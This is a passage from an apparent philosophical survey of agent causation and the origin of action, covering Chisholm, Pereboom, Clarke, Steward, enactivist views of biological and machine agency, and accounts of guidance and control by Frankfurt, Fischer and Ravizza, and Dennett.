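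Chisholm finds it harder to explain how the man's causing the brain event differs from the event's just happening, if the man undergoes no change that brings it about. He answers that in the first case the man caused the event, though there was "nothing that he did to cause it", and in the second he did not. He thinks event causation raises the same problem, since we can ask how one event's causing another differs from its merely coming before it.

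The comparison is only fair up to a point. We can test whether the hand is moving the staff by holding the hand still and seeing whether the staff stops, but we can't remove the man and keep his brain to see what it does.

Chisholm's reasoning about the dam also has a gap, because he assumes that a cause guarantees its effect. If a desire can cause an action without guaranteeing it, as Kane supposes, the man might have held back even though his desire in fact caused him to shoot. Defenders of agent causation therefore needed a different argument against theories like Kane's.

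### The disappearing agent

Defenders of agent causation have relied most on the argument that an agent disappears from any account on which only events cause her actions. The broader of its two versions applies whether or not determinism is true. Velleman wrote in 1992 that, on the standard theory, only the events inside a person produce her action, and the person "serves merely as the arena" for them. A. I. Melden had made a similar complaint in 1961, describing an agent whose desires cause her conduct as a helpless victim of what happens in her.

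Himmelreich, in *The Disappearing Agent as an Exclusion Problem*, points out that this argument works only if an action cannot have both the agent and events in her as causes. Richard Taylor seems to have assumed this in 1966, when he wrote that if he causes something, it appears to follow that no event or state in him is the real cause. Alvin Goldman rejected that assumption in 1970. Clarke largely sides with Goldman in *Free Will, Agent Causation, and "Disappearing Agents"*, where he compares agents with solvents. Water dissolves sugar even if the dissolving consists entirely of events. Clarke argues that if causation elsewhere consists of events, there is a strong presumption that it does in people too.

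Some philosophers appeal to experience to overcome that presumption. Terry Horgan observes that when you raise an arm and clench your fist, you experience yourself as moving them. You don't first notice a wish and then watch it lift your arm. This seems accurate, but failing to notice that a wish is moving your arm is different from noticing that no wish is moving it.

Velleman granted that the standard theory gives sufficient conditions for action, and thought it left something out only in full-blooded human action. *Velleman's self-referential theory of action* (Speaks 2004) describes two cases that motivate this view. An addict goes to his dealer because he wants heroin and believes the dealer has some, and a man offends his friend because of a desire he isn't aware of. In both cases the person's own attitudes cause what he does, yet he doesn't seem to participate fully in it.

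Velleman thought that the desire to act in accordance with reasons, which he believed nobody could disown, supplies what these cases lack. When motives compete, this desire adds its force to whichever motive offers the better reason. It also drives the addict to examine his craving. On this view, a motive can be the agent, since the agent is whatever performs the agent's role.

Speaks objects that Velleman seems to need two different desires. Nobody could lose the desire to act for *some* reason and remain an agent, but that desire doesn't settle which of several competing reasons to act on. A desire to act for the *best* reasons could settle this, but someone could lose it and still be an agent. Pereboom, in *Responsibility, Agency, and the Disappearing Agent Objection*, adds that even the second desire can't settle the choice when the reasons are balanced. He uses Mark Balaguer's example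 of Ralph, who is torn between staying in a small town to marry and moving to New York to play for the Giants. Ralph's reasons for each are equally strong, so when he just chooses New York, a desire to act for the best reasons can't have settled the choice.

Speaks's objection seems more damaging. A determinist can reply to Pereboom that exact ties hardly ever occur and that people escape them by something like a mental coin toss. Pereboom accepts this reply, so he puts more weight on the narrower version of the argument, which concerns only theories like Kane's.

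Pereboom says a person settles which action occurs when she determines which one occurs and makes the difference between them. Suppose Kane's businesswoman has equally strong reasons to stop and to walk on, which make each decision equally likely. The events leading up to her decision do not settle which one she makes. If only events can be causes, nothing else settles it, so she doesn't settle it and lacks the control that responsibility requires. The same problem arises when the reasons are unequal but still leave the decision open.

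Clarke replies that the businesswoman settles the matter by deciding, since it was unsettled before she decided and is settled afterward. Pereboom objects that her deciding just *is* the decision, so it can't cause the decision. He wants settling to be a kind of causal control. But Clarke thinks a theory like Kane's can provide this too. When the woman decides, she causes herself to have an intention, and her causing it may consist of her reasons causing it. She then settles the matter by causing the intention, although her reasons did not settle it in advance. Pereboom could insist that her causing the intention must not consist of events in this way, but if he builds that into the meaning of "settle", he assumes what he set out to prove. Mele was still disputing the notion of settling in 2024, in *On a Disappearing Agent Argument*.

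Clarke is right that the argument doesn't compel anyone to accept agent causation, but his alternative gives the businesswoman very little part in deciding what she does. She has both concern for the victim and ambition, one of them takes effect, and we then say that she settled the matter. People who think that originating an action takes more than this have a reason to look for another kind of cause, even if they can't prove that there is one.

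### Giving reasons a part

If an agent is an unmoved mover, it seems that reasons cannot influence what the agent does. Chisholm wanted to say that desires "incline without necessitating", in Leibniz's phrase, and he explained this with an official who would never ask for a bribe but could not bring himself to stop one if he saw someone leaving $10,000 behind his garage. However, the official's desire necessitates letting the bribe happen but not asking for it, so the example does not explain how a desire can influence an act without necessitating it.

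In *Agent causation*, Timothy O'Connor suggests that people are better described as "not wholly moved movers". A woman's lateness, her habits and the rain may strongly incline her to hail a taxi, but she still has to bring about the action herself. O'Connor treats agent causation and event causation as two species of one basic idea, producing something. Hume's followers reject that idea because they think causation is only a regular pattern of one thing following another. O'Connor thinks that anyone who already rejects their account of event causation, such as a hammer breaking a vase, has no reason to find production by an agent unintelligible.

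Gasser, in *Agent-causation and Its Place in Nature*, goes further and argues that things, rather than events, produce all effects. Salt, for example, dissolves because of a power it has. He thinks we even feel such powers directly, as when a dumbbell pulls on our arms.

Gasser's view makes agent causation less mysterious but also less distinctive. Salt dissolves when someone drops it in water. If people's powers worked the same way, their surroundings would cause them to act, and they would no longer satisfy the strict reading. O'Connor therefore needs a power that circumstances make available to the agent without causing the agent to use it.

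Clarke developed, but did not endorse, a theory on which the agent and events cause the action together. The woman's reasons make it more or less likely that she will raise her arm, and if she does, they are among its causes. She is also a cause in her own right, and her contribution settles which of the open possibilities occurs. The theory meets Davidson's requirement, because the reason a person acts on is one that helped to cause the act. It also requires that agents and events can cause the same action, which Taylor thought impossible. But if they can, the broader disappearing-agent argument fails, so Clarke's theory has to rely on the narrower one.

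### Why the action happens when it does

C. D. Broad raised the best-known objection to agent causation in his inaugural lecture at Cambridge, *Determinism, Indeterminism, and Libertarianism* (1934). When one event causes another, the time of the first helps to explain the time of the second, as when a bridge collapses at noon because a bomb went off at noon. But an agent is not an event and doesn't happen at any time. If a woman stands at a kerb from 8.40 to 8.45 and is the whole cause of her arm's going up, nothing about the cause explains why it went up at 8.42. Broad concluded that something that doesn't happen at a time could not cause an event. Kant had similarly claimed, in his argument for a first beginning, that a cause that had always existed would always have had its effect.

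The natural reply is that her circumstances changed. A taxi came round the corner at 8.42, and until then she had nothing to hail. On views like O'Connor's, the taxi gave her an opportunity to use a power she already had. On Clarke's theory, one of the causes of her action was her seeing the taxi, an event that occurred at a particular time.

A defender of the strict reading, however, can't say that the taxi fully explains the woman's action. If the taxi triggered her power as water triggers the salt's, something caused her to act. She must have been able to raise her arm half a second later, or to let the taxi go by, and nothing explains why she did neither. Broad's objection does not show that agent causation is impossible, since nothing seems to explain the timing of a radium atom's decay either, and we don't usually conclude that it can't decay. But to the extent that we can explain when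 the woman acted, we do so by citing events, and her being a cause adds nothing to the explanation.

### Causing one's own causing

Reid replied to an early version of the regress objection, which he traced to Hobbes. The objection was that if freedom is the ability to do what one wills, then willing freely would mean willing to will, which would require a further act of will, and so on without end. Reid instead defined liberty as a power over the will itself, which a person can use without a previous act of will.

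But Reid's own principles seem to lead to another regress. He held that every change has a cause, which produces the change by exerting its power. An exertion of power happens at a particular time, so it looks like a change too. The woman must then have caused her exertion by another exertion, which she must also have caused, and so on. She would have to complete infinitely many exertions before she could raise her arm.

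In 1971 Chisholm suggested that a person who causes something also causes her causing of it, and Pereboom adapts the idea. If the woman causes her arm to rise, it follows that there is an event of her causing it to rise. Pereboom proposes that she brings about this second event in bringing about the first, without doing anything extra. The resulting series never ends, but it is supposed to be harmless, just as it is harmless that a true sentence is also truly true. I have doubts about that, but the weak step is the move from saying that the second event follows to saying that she causes it. When a man dies of poison, it follows that his wife is a widow, but his death does not produce her widowhood in the way that the poison produced his death.

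O'Connor answers more simply by identifying an action with the agent's causing of something within herself, such as an intention. Since this causing is already her activity, she doesn't need to control it by some further activity. Pereboom objects that the agent then has no causal relation to her own decision, which would make O'Connor's view noncausal, like Ginet's and McCann's.

Pereboom is partly right. Stopping the regress here means accepting that nothing causes the woman's causing, so O'Connor must either give up Reid's principle that every change has a cause or deny that causing something is a change. Both strict readings therefore end in something uncaused, but Ginet's volition merely feels as if the agent were producing something, whereas O'Connor thinks she really is.

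### Whether chance returns

That difference ought to matter in van Inwagen's replays. Suppose Alice has the power to cause either a truthful answer or a lie. She causes the truthful answer in some replays and the lie in others, though her reasons and power are the same in all of them until she does so. Clarke argues that the difference between replays still looks like luck, even if her causing does not consist of events and no law of nature governs it. Giving her the power to settle the matter doesn't remove the apparent luck, because she settles it differently in different replays.

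Pereboom replies that Alice exercises her control in causing the answer, not in anything that happens beforehand. Comparing the replays only up to the moment before she acts therefore leaves out her exercise of control. The replays differ in that exercise, since she causes a truthful answer in one and a lie in another.

This gives a defender of agent causation a cause that Kane lacked, one that could settle what Alice's reasons left open. But the original puzzle was how the same Alice, with the same reasons, could be in charge of which answer she gave. In his reply, Pereboom explains only where her control would be if she had it. Anyone who doubted that she controls an undetermined choice will have the same doubt about an undetermined exercise of her power.

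Pereboom thinks that agent causation could give people free will, but that they probably don't have this causal power because it fits badly with physics. Consider a large class of possible actions, each with a physical part that the laws of nature give a probability of 0.32. We should expect about 32 per cent of them to occur. If agents settle each case independently of those laws, he argues, it would be a wild coincidence for their choices to match that proportion.

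Clarke denies that anyone has given a good argument for putting agent causation beyond the reach of laws. If a person's reasons fix how likely she is to cause each action, it is no coincidence that she acts in the proportions the laws predict. This seems a good reply, but it makes the agent's contribution hard to find. Two women might have the same reasons and the same probability of hailing a taxi, though one causes the action together with her reasons and the other's reasons cause it alone. We could not tell which was which from a record of their actions, however long.

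Ned Markosian and Dana Nelkin avoid the conflict with physics differently, by making agent causation compatible with determinism. On their view, an agent is a cause in her own right even if earlier events cause her to act. This would restore the agent whom Velleman found missing from the standard account of action, but it drops the strict reading's condition that nothing causes the agent to act.

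It is also unclear why only people should have the power to act without being caused to. Reid denied that animals have it because he thought it would be useless without judgement. But if a person plays no part in her actions when only events inside her cause them, the same is true of a spider. The philosopher Helen Steward has argued that animals also settle what they do.

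## Self-movement in living things

Steward thinks that a spider crossing a table already originates an action. She thinks philosophers usually make the mistake of looking for the origin of action in something that human beings have and koalas and spiders lack, such as a will or the ability to weigh reasons, and of assuming that the rest of nature runs like a machine. She adds that a theory on which human beings are the only large objects to escape determinism looks like special pleading for our species.

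She calls her position *agency incompatibilism*. On this view, determinism would rule out all action, free or not, including a cow's walk or a person's absent-minded scratching of her head. It is a version of the intermediate reading because it requires that something was open until the animal acted.

### Steward's argument from settling

Steward presented her argument in *A Metaphysics for Freedom* (2012). Clarke, in *Agency and Incompatibilism*, reconstructs it roughly as follows:

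1. Whenever an animal acts, it settles at that moment some question about how its body will move.
2. Nothing can settle a question at a given moment if earlier events have already settled it.
3. If determinism is true, the past and the laws of nature settled every such question long before the animal existed.
4. So if determinism is true, no animal ever acts.

Steward adds that animals plainly do move themselves, and she concludes that determinism is false.

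Clarke also explains what "settle" has to mean here. An action settles whether something happens if, given the laws of nature, the action guarantees one answer and nothing earlier guaranteed either answer. When the spider steps to the left of a crumb, its step guarantees that it goes left. The step settles whether the spider goes left if nothing earlier guaranteed that it would or that it wouldn't.

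Steward accepts that an unstable atom can also settle questions in this sense, when it emits a particle that nothing had determined it to emit. So she needs more than an open future to distinguish the spider from the atom. She says that an animal acts by using a *two-way power*, a power either to make a movement or not to make it.

Instinct seems to be a problem for Steward, since a bored cat that spots a mouse may be unable to keep from stalking it. She accepts this, but the cat can still go round either side of a bush, wait a little longer or stop to look again. Likewise, a mother whose children are trapped in a burning house may be unable to stay outside, but she can go in by the front door or the back. So Steward requires only that what the agent does can be described, perhaps in great detail, as something it was able not to do.

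Steward (2013), in *Responses*, says that people usually settle what they do and not just how they do it, because their reasons seldom single out one course of action. While writing her reply, for example, she had reasons to finish it, go for a swim and tidy up, and she saw no reason to think that these reasons had an exact order of strength.

The cat makes the first step of the argument more plausible, but it also raises the question of what the openness is for, since a cat that was bound to take one particular route could stalk the mouse just as skilfully. Steward's theory also faces the problem of luck, which *Agency incompatibilism, luck, and intelligibility* (Stockdale, 2024) describes as one of the most formidable obstacles for theories that base free will on indeterminism. If God replayed the hunt as he replayed Alice's choice, the cat would go left of the bush in some replays and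 right in others. This is less troubling than Alice's case, because either route will do and we don't need to blame the cat for its choice.

### Whether settling needs an open future

Clarke grants that "settle" can mean what Steward needs it to mean, but he sees no reason to think agency involves settling in that sense. Suppose he reads about the Kennedy assassination, talks to experts and makes up his mind whether Oswald acted alone. At that moment he settles what he believes. If determinism is true, conditions at the beginning of the world already guaranteed that he would reach this belief. But he had not made up his mind before, and what he came to believe depended on how he used his powers of judgement. Likewise, a professor who tells a student that her choice of courses is up to her isn't taking a position on determinism.

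Steward had tried to rule out such readings by stressing the time at which something is settled. In a row of falling dominoes, the fall of the third may in a weak sense settle whether the fourth falls, but she said it can't settle this *at the time it happens*, because the first push had already settled it. In *Replies to Randolph Clarke, John Bishop and Helen Beebee* (Steward 2014), she concedes that this doesn't work, because someone can settle at a given time, in one sense, what earlier events had already settled in another.

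The dominoes are a problem for compatibilists as well. Whether the fourth domino falls depends on the third, which is not an agent, so compatibilists have to say what kind of dependence matters. Sean Clancy suggests that the outcome must depend on the agent's mental states. In his example, Rufus wants to save money on petrol but dislikes travelling with strangers. Determinism is true and Rufus is bound to board the bus, but he wouldn't board it if his attitudes were different. Steward replies that Rufus's attitudes and other properties then settle what happens, which leaves nothing for Rufus to settle.

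This is the problem of the disappearing agent again, and Clarke's comparison with solvents still seems a good answer. If water dissolves sugar through its properties, Rufus may board the bus through his. Steward insists that an agent can be a cause only if nothing necessitates what the agent does, but she recognises that this returns the argument to the original disagreement.

She puts more weight on evidence from psychology. She says that what our concept of agency contains is an empirical question, and that even young infants treat animate things differently from inanimate ones. She thinks this early distinction develops into a concept of something that moves its own body, has some kind of point of view, can want and try, and settles some of its movements in a way that earlier events did not make inevitable.

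The evidence Steward cites supports the last part of this concept much less well than the rest. A baby who expects a beetle, but not a ball, to start moving by itself may expect only that the beetle can move when nothing pushes it. That expectation would be correct even in a deterministic world. Steward admits that she has no conclusive argument and that experimental work on the question is at an early stage.

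Even if everyone's concept of agency included an open future, animals might not fit the concept exactly. Eagle, in his *AJP Book Note* on Steward's book, compares agency with adaptation. People once thought that an animal could be well adapted only if a designer had made it so. When they learned otherwise, they dropped the belief in a designer but still called animals well adapted. Eagle thinks that if physicists found deterministic laws for every constituent of animal bodies, we would still call animals agents.

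Steward denies that physicists alone can decide whether determinism is true, because it is a claim about all facts, including those about stock markets and elections. But she has said that if they ever established it beyond dispute, she would have to withdraw her claim that agency requires indeterminism. This concession is sensible, and it means her first premise works better as a hypothesis about animals than as part of the meaning of "action". Biologists can investigate such a hypothesis, and experiments on fruit flies bear on it.

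### How a whole animal can move its parts

Steward also has to explain how an animal can cause anything that events inside it don't cause. She does not believe in souls. On her view, an agent is an animal, and agent causation is the whole animal's influence on its parts. A driver who presses the clutch pedal moves plates she may never have heard of, and an animal can likewise move its neurons without knowing it. But the animal controls its neurons while they are active, rather than first doing something that sets them off, as Chisholm's prime mover seems to do.

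Steward believes in such control because action requires many things to happen together. When an animal dances, neurons in different regions of its brain have to fire in the right order, and its muscles have to keep it upright while they move its legs. Citing an earlier arrangement of neurons, even if it was sufficient for the present one, replaces one enormous coincidence with another, because the earlier arrangement was just as intricate. According to Steward, the coincidence disappears only when we say that the animal was trying to dance.

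She is right that we need to mention the animal's aim. However, an autopilot also coordinates flaps, rudder and engines, and we explain why they move together by saying that the autopilot is holding the aircraft at a certain height. It could do this in a deterministic world, so coordination is a reason to explain behaviour by reference to the whole system, but not to think that the future is open.

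Henry Potter and Kevin Mitchell also want the whole organism to be a cause. Their article *Naturalising Agent Causation* (2022) shares its title with a chapter of Potter's doctoral thesis, and it sets out eight criteria:

1. Thermodynamic autonomy: a living cell keeps itself different from its surroundings, behind a membrane that controls what goes in and out. There is then a distinct thing that could be a cause.
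2. Persistence: the cell works to stay in that condition and replaces its materials as it does so. The same organism can therefore act now and again later.
3. Endogenous activity: the organism's inner state produces activity that no present stimulus triggers. It doesn't have to wait for something to set it going.
4. Holistic integration: its parts depend on one another so much that no single part deserves the credit for what it does. This excludes a mere bundle of separate reflexes.
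5. Low-level indeterminacy: the physical details at one moment don't fix the details at the next. This leaves room for the organisation of the whole to make a difference.
6. Multiple realisability: many arrangements of molecules can make up the same state of the whole. If a spider would have frozen under any arrangement that amounted to noticing a shadow, its noticing the shadow explains why it froze better than the exact arrangement does.
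7. Historicity: evolution and the organism's own past have shaped how it responds. A full explanation of its behaviour therefore includes its history as well as whatever triggered it just now.
8. Agent-level normativity: things can go well or badly for the organism as a whole, and it acts for reasons at that level. The spider flees because the shadow threatens the spider, not because it threatens one of its neurons.

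Potter and Mitchell treat each criterion as a matter of degree. In *Developing a Naturalistic Metaphysics for Biological Agency*, Potter (2025) describes the result as an entirely non-mysterious form of agent causation, because it relies on thermodynamics and systems biology and adds no power from outside nature. In a later chapter, however, he argues that the evidence does not support the claim that organisms literally and purposively control their own development.

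Potter and Mitchell explain how "the spider did it" could be more than shorthand for a description of its molecules. Their account is not agent causation in Chisholm's sense, because none of the eight criteria requires that nothing cause the organism to act, and historicity implies that earlier events helped to make it act as it does.

Low-level indeterminacy is the weakest part of their explanation. If a spider's organisation changed the probabilities that physical laws set for events in its nerve cells, it would conflict with physics in the way that worried Pereboom. A better answer is that organisation acts as a constraint, as a river's banks determine where the water goes without changing the laws that govern it. But constraints would also do this in a deterministic world, so a compatibilist could accept the other seven criteria, which account for most of what makes the organism the source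 of its behaviour.

### The bacterium and the stone

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde are enactivists, who think that cognition consists in an organism's active dealings with its surroundings rather than in computation with inner symbols. In *Defining Agency* (2009), they define an agent as a system whose organisation adaptively regulates its exchanges with its environment and so helps to keep the system in existence. They think that even very simple precursors of cells could qualify.

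Tomczyk (2024), in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, explains their three conditions. *Individuality* means the system separates itself from its surroundings, so its boundary doesn't exist only because an observer drew it. *Interactional asymmetry* means the system is a source of activity in its environment and isn't just acted on by outside forces. *Normativity* means the system regulates its activity by norms that come from what it needs to survive.

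Barandiaran and his colleagues explain the asymmetry between an agent and its environment by saying that the agent *modulates* their coupling, meaning that it alters the conditions that determine how the two affect each other. Force can't explain the asymmetry, since a stone rolling down a hill pulls on the Earth exactly as hard as the Earth pulls on it. The source of the energy can't explain it either, since a gull gliding on the wind takes its energy from the air but chooses its course by tilting its wings.

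The stone's shape and the slope determine where it goes. It may chip or bounce on the way, but it does not adjust how the slope acts on it.

A bacterium such as *E. coli* swims in fairly straight runs, interrupted by tumbles that leave it pointing in a new direction. As it swims, it compares the current sugar concentration with that of a few seconds earlier. If the concentration is rising, it tumbles less often, so its runs towards the sugar last longer than its runs away from it. Nothing pushes it up the gradient, and a dead bacterium would only drift. Horibe and Suzuki (2025), in *Agency at the Interface*, point out that bacteria swim away from the sugars and amino acids that otherwise attract them when these become concentrated enough to harm them.

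The direction a bacterium faces after a tumble is largely random, and the bacterium contributes by regulating how long it swims in each direction. It could do this equally well if a deterministic process produced the tumbles, so the randomness is not what makes the swimming its own. Some theorists in this tradition disagree. According to Tomczyk, the biologist Howard Pattee held that action occurs only where there is a choice between alternatives, and that everything else is just a law-governed sequence of states. But the asymmetry condition doesn't require an open future, so a bacterium could satisfy it and still fail the intermediate reading.

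The other two conditions rule out cases that asymmetry alone doesn't settle. The tremor of a person with Parkinson's disease comes from inside her, but she isn't its agent because, according to Barandiaran and his colleagues, it serves no norm of hers. A newborn kitten is not the agent when its mother carries it to a warmer place, because the mother is the source of the movement. Fred Cummins objected that the source is inside the system if we count the whole feline family as one system. Tomczyk accepts this and argues that a person together with a smartphone can be an agent too.

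This makes the second condition depend heavily on the first. If observers may draw the boundary wherever it suits them, they can count almost any outside push as self-movement by including its source inside the boundary. The kitten and its mother have separate skins and metabolisms, which seems a better reason to count them as two animals than any observer's purpose is to count them as one.

### Whether an agent has to keep itself going

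Several authors use this account of organisms to argue that machines can't be agents. Jaeger's *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023) starts from *autopoiesis*, the process by which a living thing continually makes its own parts. A cell's enzymes, for example, help produce the enzymes that keep the cell going. A living thing's most basic goal is to go on existing, and nobody gave it that goal. An algorithm gets its goals from the people who write its instructions or choose its data, so Jaeger argues that it always acts on behalf of someone else. This argument doesn't depend on how capable machines are.

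Horibe and Suzuki reach a similar conclusion by comparing several systems. They ask whether a system compresses many details into a few variables of its own, whether such large-scale variables in turn constrain the details, and where the system's goals come from.

| System | Compresses detail | Large-scale variables constrain the details | Origin of its goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling stone | No | No | It has none |
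| Watt governor, which regulates a steam engine's speed | No | Yes | Its designer |
| Large language model, an AI system trained on text | Yes | Yes | Its designers and training data |
| Bacterium | Yes | Yes | Keeping its metabolism going |
| Human being | Yes | Yes | The same, plus long-term commitments and social life |

The language model resembles the bacterium on the first two tests. Horibe and Suzuki argue that the model is not an agent, because people's objectives shaped its organisation, whereas the bacterium's organisation serves to sustain the bacterium.

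On their view, a machine could become an agent if it had to meet requirements for its own continued existence, and they suggest that engineers explore this. Barandiaran and his colleagues also say that the organisation they describe isn't restricted to living organisms. Jaeger is more pessimistic. He accepts that a program can simulate self-production but argues that a computer keeps its software separate from its hardware, while in a cell the two continually produce each other. Soto and Sonnenschein (2025), in *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, add that an AI system cannot make the material it runs on.

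These differences between cells and computers are real, but it is less clear that they bear on action, since organisms often act in ways that don't help them survive. A worker honeybee that stings a person usually dies. Jaeger replies that most such sacrifices benefit relatives, and he treats human suicide as a peculiar exception. The benefit to the hive explains why bees evolved to sting, but the sting doesn't help this bee survive, and it still starts with the bee. A hunger strike is an even clearer case of acting against one's own survival.

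Jaeger could say that his condition applies to agents and not to individual actions, so that only a being that maintains itself can have any aims, including self-destructive ones. We can test this with an imaginary robot spider that steps around crumbs, freezes when a shadow passes and corrects itself when it slips. A technician charges its battery and replaces its worn legs. Now suppose that engineers enable it to find its own power and build its own legs. The spider may now have something to lose if it walks off the table. But it steps around crumbs exactly as it did before, and it is hard to see why doing so should count as an action only after the upgrade.

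Self-maintenance can also occur without action. A woman in a coma heals her wounds and fights infections, so she has a great deal at stake, but she isn't doing anything. Di Paolo thinks that a simpler system could likewise produce itself and yet be unable to respond to threats, so he requires an agent to be adaptive as well.

An enactivist might answer that without norms we couldn't distinguish the robot's steps from a tremor. Some norm seems necessary, but a norm of survival gives the wrong results. Shivering helps keep a person alive, yet it isn't something she does in the way that hailing a taxi is. The hunger striker's gesture is plainly something she does, even though it endangers her life. It differs from a tremor because she directs it towards an aim, whether or not that aim keeps her alive.

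The robot's aims came from its engineers, and Soto and Sonnenschein ask whether the machine or its creator would judge its success. If an agent's aims cannot come from someone else, the robot is not an agent. Teaching it to repair its legs would not answer this objection if the engineers also gave it the aim of repairing them. Self-maintenance is more relevant to whether success matters to the system itself, though it may not be necessary for that. A being that could suffer would have something at stake even if it relied entirely on others to stay alive.

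## Guidance and flexible control

On the weak reading, an action starts with someone if she controls it, even if its causes reach back before she was born. The hunger striker controls her refusal to eat even if her upbringing gave her the convictions behind it. Defenders of this reading need an account of control that doesn't require actions to be uncaused. The simplest account, that people control whatever their beliefs and desires cause them to do, is wrong.

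### The climber who lets go

Davidson gave the counterexample himself in 1973. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so badly that his hands go slack and the rope slips through them. His desire and belief cause his hands to open, and they would also give him a reason to open them. Yet his grip fails much as it might in a spasm, so letting the man go is not something he does.

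Philosophers call this *causal deviance*, because the right mental states cause the right movement by the wrong route. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as the most serious problem for the standard theory. It is hard to say what the right route is without simply answering "the one that makes the movement an action", and Davidson doubted that anyone could do so.

Adding an intention doesn't help. Suppose the climber decides to let go on a count of three, and the decision horrifies him so much that his hands go slack at two. His intention has now caused the movement, but he still hasn't carried out the intention. We also can't require the intention to cause the movement directly, since every intention works through nerves and muscles. The trouble seems to be that the climber's panic doesn't respond to what he is trying to do. It would not have closed his hands again if he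 had changed his mind. O’Brien (2019), in *Intentional agency*, notes that defenders of the standard theory such as John Bishop want mental states to guide a movement as it unfolds, as well as cause it.

Baril argues that neither event causation nor agent causation can solve the problem, but that his own appeal to a disposition to endorse one's behaviour can. His account works for a climber who is appalled when the rope slips. But another climber might be glad to be rid of the weight, even though his grip had merely failed.

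### Guidance while the movement lasts

Harry Frankfurt's "The Problem of Action" (1978) explains action entirely in terms of guidance. He describes the problem as explaining the contrast between "what an agent does and what merely happens to him" (quoted in *Mind and Reality Lecture 12*). Frankfurt objected that causal theories distinguish actions from other movements by what happened beforehand, which implies that two movements could be exactly alike while they last even though only one is an action. He thought that a person who acts must stand in some special relation to her movement while it is going on.

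That relation is *guidance*, and it doesn't require her to intervene. In Frankfurt's example, a driver lets gravity carry his car downhill. He is content with its speed and direction, so he never brakes or turns the wheel. He is still guiding the car, because he is ready to step in if something goes wrong and is able to do so more or less effectively. If he fell asleep, the car might follow the same path for a while, but he would no longer be guiding it.

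The unnerved climber lacks this kind of control over his hands, whereas a climber who drops his partner on purpose can tighten his grip if the rope catches on his sleeve or he changes his mind. Similarly, the woman hailing a taxi will push her arm back up if a passer-by knocks it down, but when the physiotherapist lifts her arm, the physiotherapist makes the corrections.

Frankfurt thought the same contrast applied to spiders. A spider may walk across the ground, or a boy may tie strings to its legs and move them. Frankfurt concluded that action can't depend on a higher faculty that only people have, or on anything else that spiders lack. *Mind and Reality Lecture 12* raises the objection that spiders may have intentions, in which case the example doesn't count against theories that define action by intention. But we can tell the two cases apart without first finding out whether spiders intend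 anything, which suggests that we are relying on something simpler than intention.

The guidance view is less clear about *whose* guidance counts. A person's pupils widen in the dark and narrow in the light. Something in her regulates and corrects them, but she doesn't. Frankfurt accepted this and said that the agent herself must do the guiding, not some mechanism inside her. That brings back the problem of the disappearing agent. One plausible answer is that she can fit her arm's movement to her other aims, while her pupils respond to the light whatever her aims are. Buehler's *Guidance of Visual Attention* uses psychological research to develop an account of guidance by the individual.

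### Control without alternatives

Frankfurt's view of guidance is also in tension with his most famous argument, from 1969, that a person can be responsible for what she does even if she could not have done anything else. Suppose a man votes for a candidate after thinking it over. Unknown to him, a scientist has put a device in his brain that would have made him vote the same way if he had begun to waver. He doesn't waver, so the device does nothing. He seems fully responsible for his vote, although he had no alternative.

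The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci argues that Frankfurt's two ideas conflict. The coasting driver guides his car because he could correct its course, but the voter could not have intervened to change his vote. If acting requires guidance, and guidance requires the ability to intervene, then the voter seems not to have acted.

In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza distinguish *guidance control* from *regulative control*, which includes the power to make things go differently. Their example is a learner in a car with dual controls. She wants to turn right and steers the car that way. If she had tried to go anywhere else, the instructor would have taken over and turned right anyway. She has guidance control of the turn but lacks regulative control over where the car goes. In *Responsibility and Self Expression*, Fischer argues that guidance control is the only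 control that responsibility requires.

An agent has guidance control over an action when the process that leads to it, which Fischer and Ravizza call the mechanism, is responsive to reasons and is the agent's own.

We test whether a mechanism is responsive to reasons by keeping it fixed and considering what it would have done given sufficient reason to act differently. In the voter's case, we keep his ordinary deliberation fixed, so we ignore what the device would have done. If his candidate had been caught taking bribes, his deliberation might well have led him to vote for someone else. The climber's panic fails this test because it would have opened his hands even if he had learned that his own child was on the rope.

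A mechanism can pass the test even if determinism is true, because a deterministic process can produce different results in different circumstances. An incompatibilist will object that the voter's deliberation could not have gone differently in the circumstances he was actually in. Fischer can agree, because this counts against his view only if responsibility requires regulative control.

Fischer and Ravizza ask more of a person's ability to recognise reasons than of her ability to act on them. She must recognise reasons in a pattern that others can understand. Someone fails this requirement if she would refuse to pay £500 for a concert ticket because it is too expensive, but sees nothing wrong with paying £600. To be able to act on reasons, she only needs the mechanism behind her action to lead her to act on a reason in one possible case, because they think a mechanism that can react to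 one reason can react to any. Mele objected with the case of a man whose fear of going outdoors keeps him from his daughter's wedding next door. He would leave if his house caught fire, so he meets the condition, but he hardly seems in control of staying at home. Mele's objection is convincing because responsiveness surely comes in degrees, and being able to act on an overwhelming reason doesn't show that someone can act on an ordinary one.

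The second part, ownership, is meant to exclude cases where someone else implanted the mechanism. Fischer and Ravizza say that people make their mechanisms their own by taking responsibility for them, usually as they grow up. A child comes to see that her choices affect the world, and accepts from experience that others may fairly praise or blame her for the results. Taylor (2010), in *Moral Responsibility and Subverting Causes*, argues that responsiveness and ownership together are not sufficient for responsibility. Either way, this kind of ownership is too strict a requirement for self-origination, because it would exclude spiders, which don't see themselves as fair targets of blame.

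*The Necessity of Learning for Agency* (Räz, 2016) proposes a simpler kind of ownership, which comes from learning. Its example is a program that plays a game against an attacker. The attacker displays an arrow pointing left or right and then moves, and the program has to block it by moving the same way. The arrows mean nothing to the program at first. But each success makes it more likely to respond to that arrow in the same way again, so it gradually learns to block the attacks. The program's designers chose how it learns, but Räz argues that they hand control over to it as it learns.

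This explains well how a machine could come to have control that its makers lack. It is less convincing as a condition on all agency. Räz accepts that human beings are not agents at birth. Under this condition, a young spider that steps around a pebble on its first walk would not be an agent either, even though it guides its legs as well as an older spider does.

### What a thermostat controls

In *Elbow Room* (1984), Daniel Dennett defined control more generally: A controls B if A can drive B into whichever of B's normal range of states A wants B to be in. The definition puts no condition on where A's wants came from. It also gives Dennett a reply to the fear that if determinism is true, the past controls us. The past has no wants and cannot monitor what we do or correct us when we stray, so it may cause our actions without controlling us.

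A thermostat is set to 20 degrees and wired to a heater. The heater's normal states are on and off, and the thermostat can put it into either. If a setting can count as a want, the thermostat controls the heater, and Dennett does allow controllers to have states that are merely like desires. The thermostat has less control over the room. It can keep the temperature near 20 degrees on a winter night, but on a summer afternoon the room may reach 28 degrees and the thermostat cannot cool it. It also never "wants" any temperature except the one on the dial.

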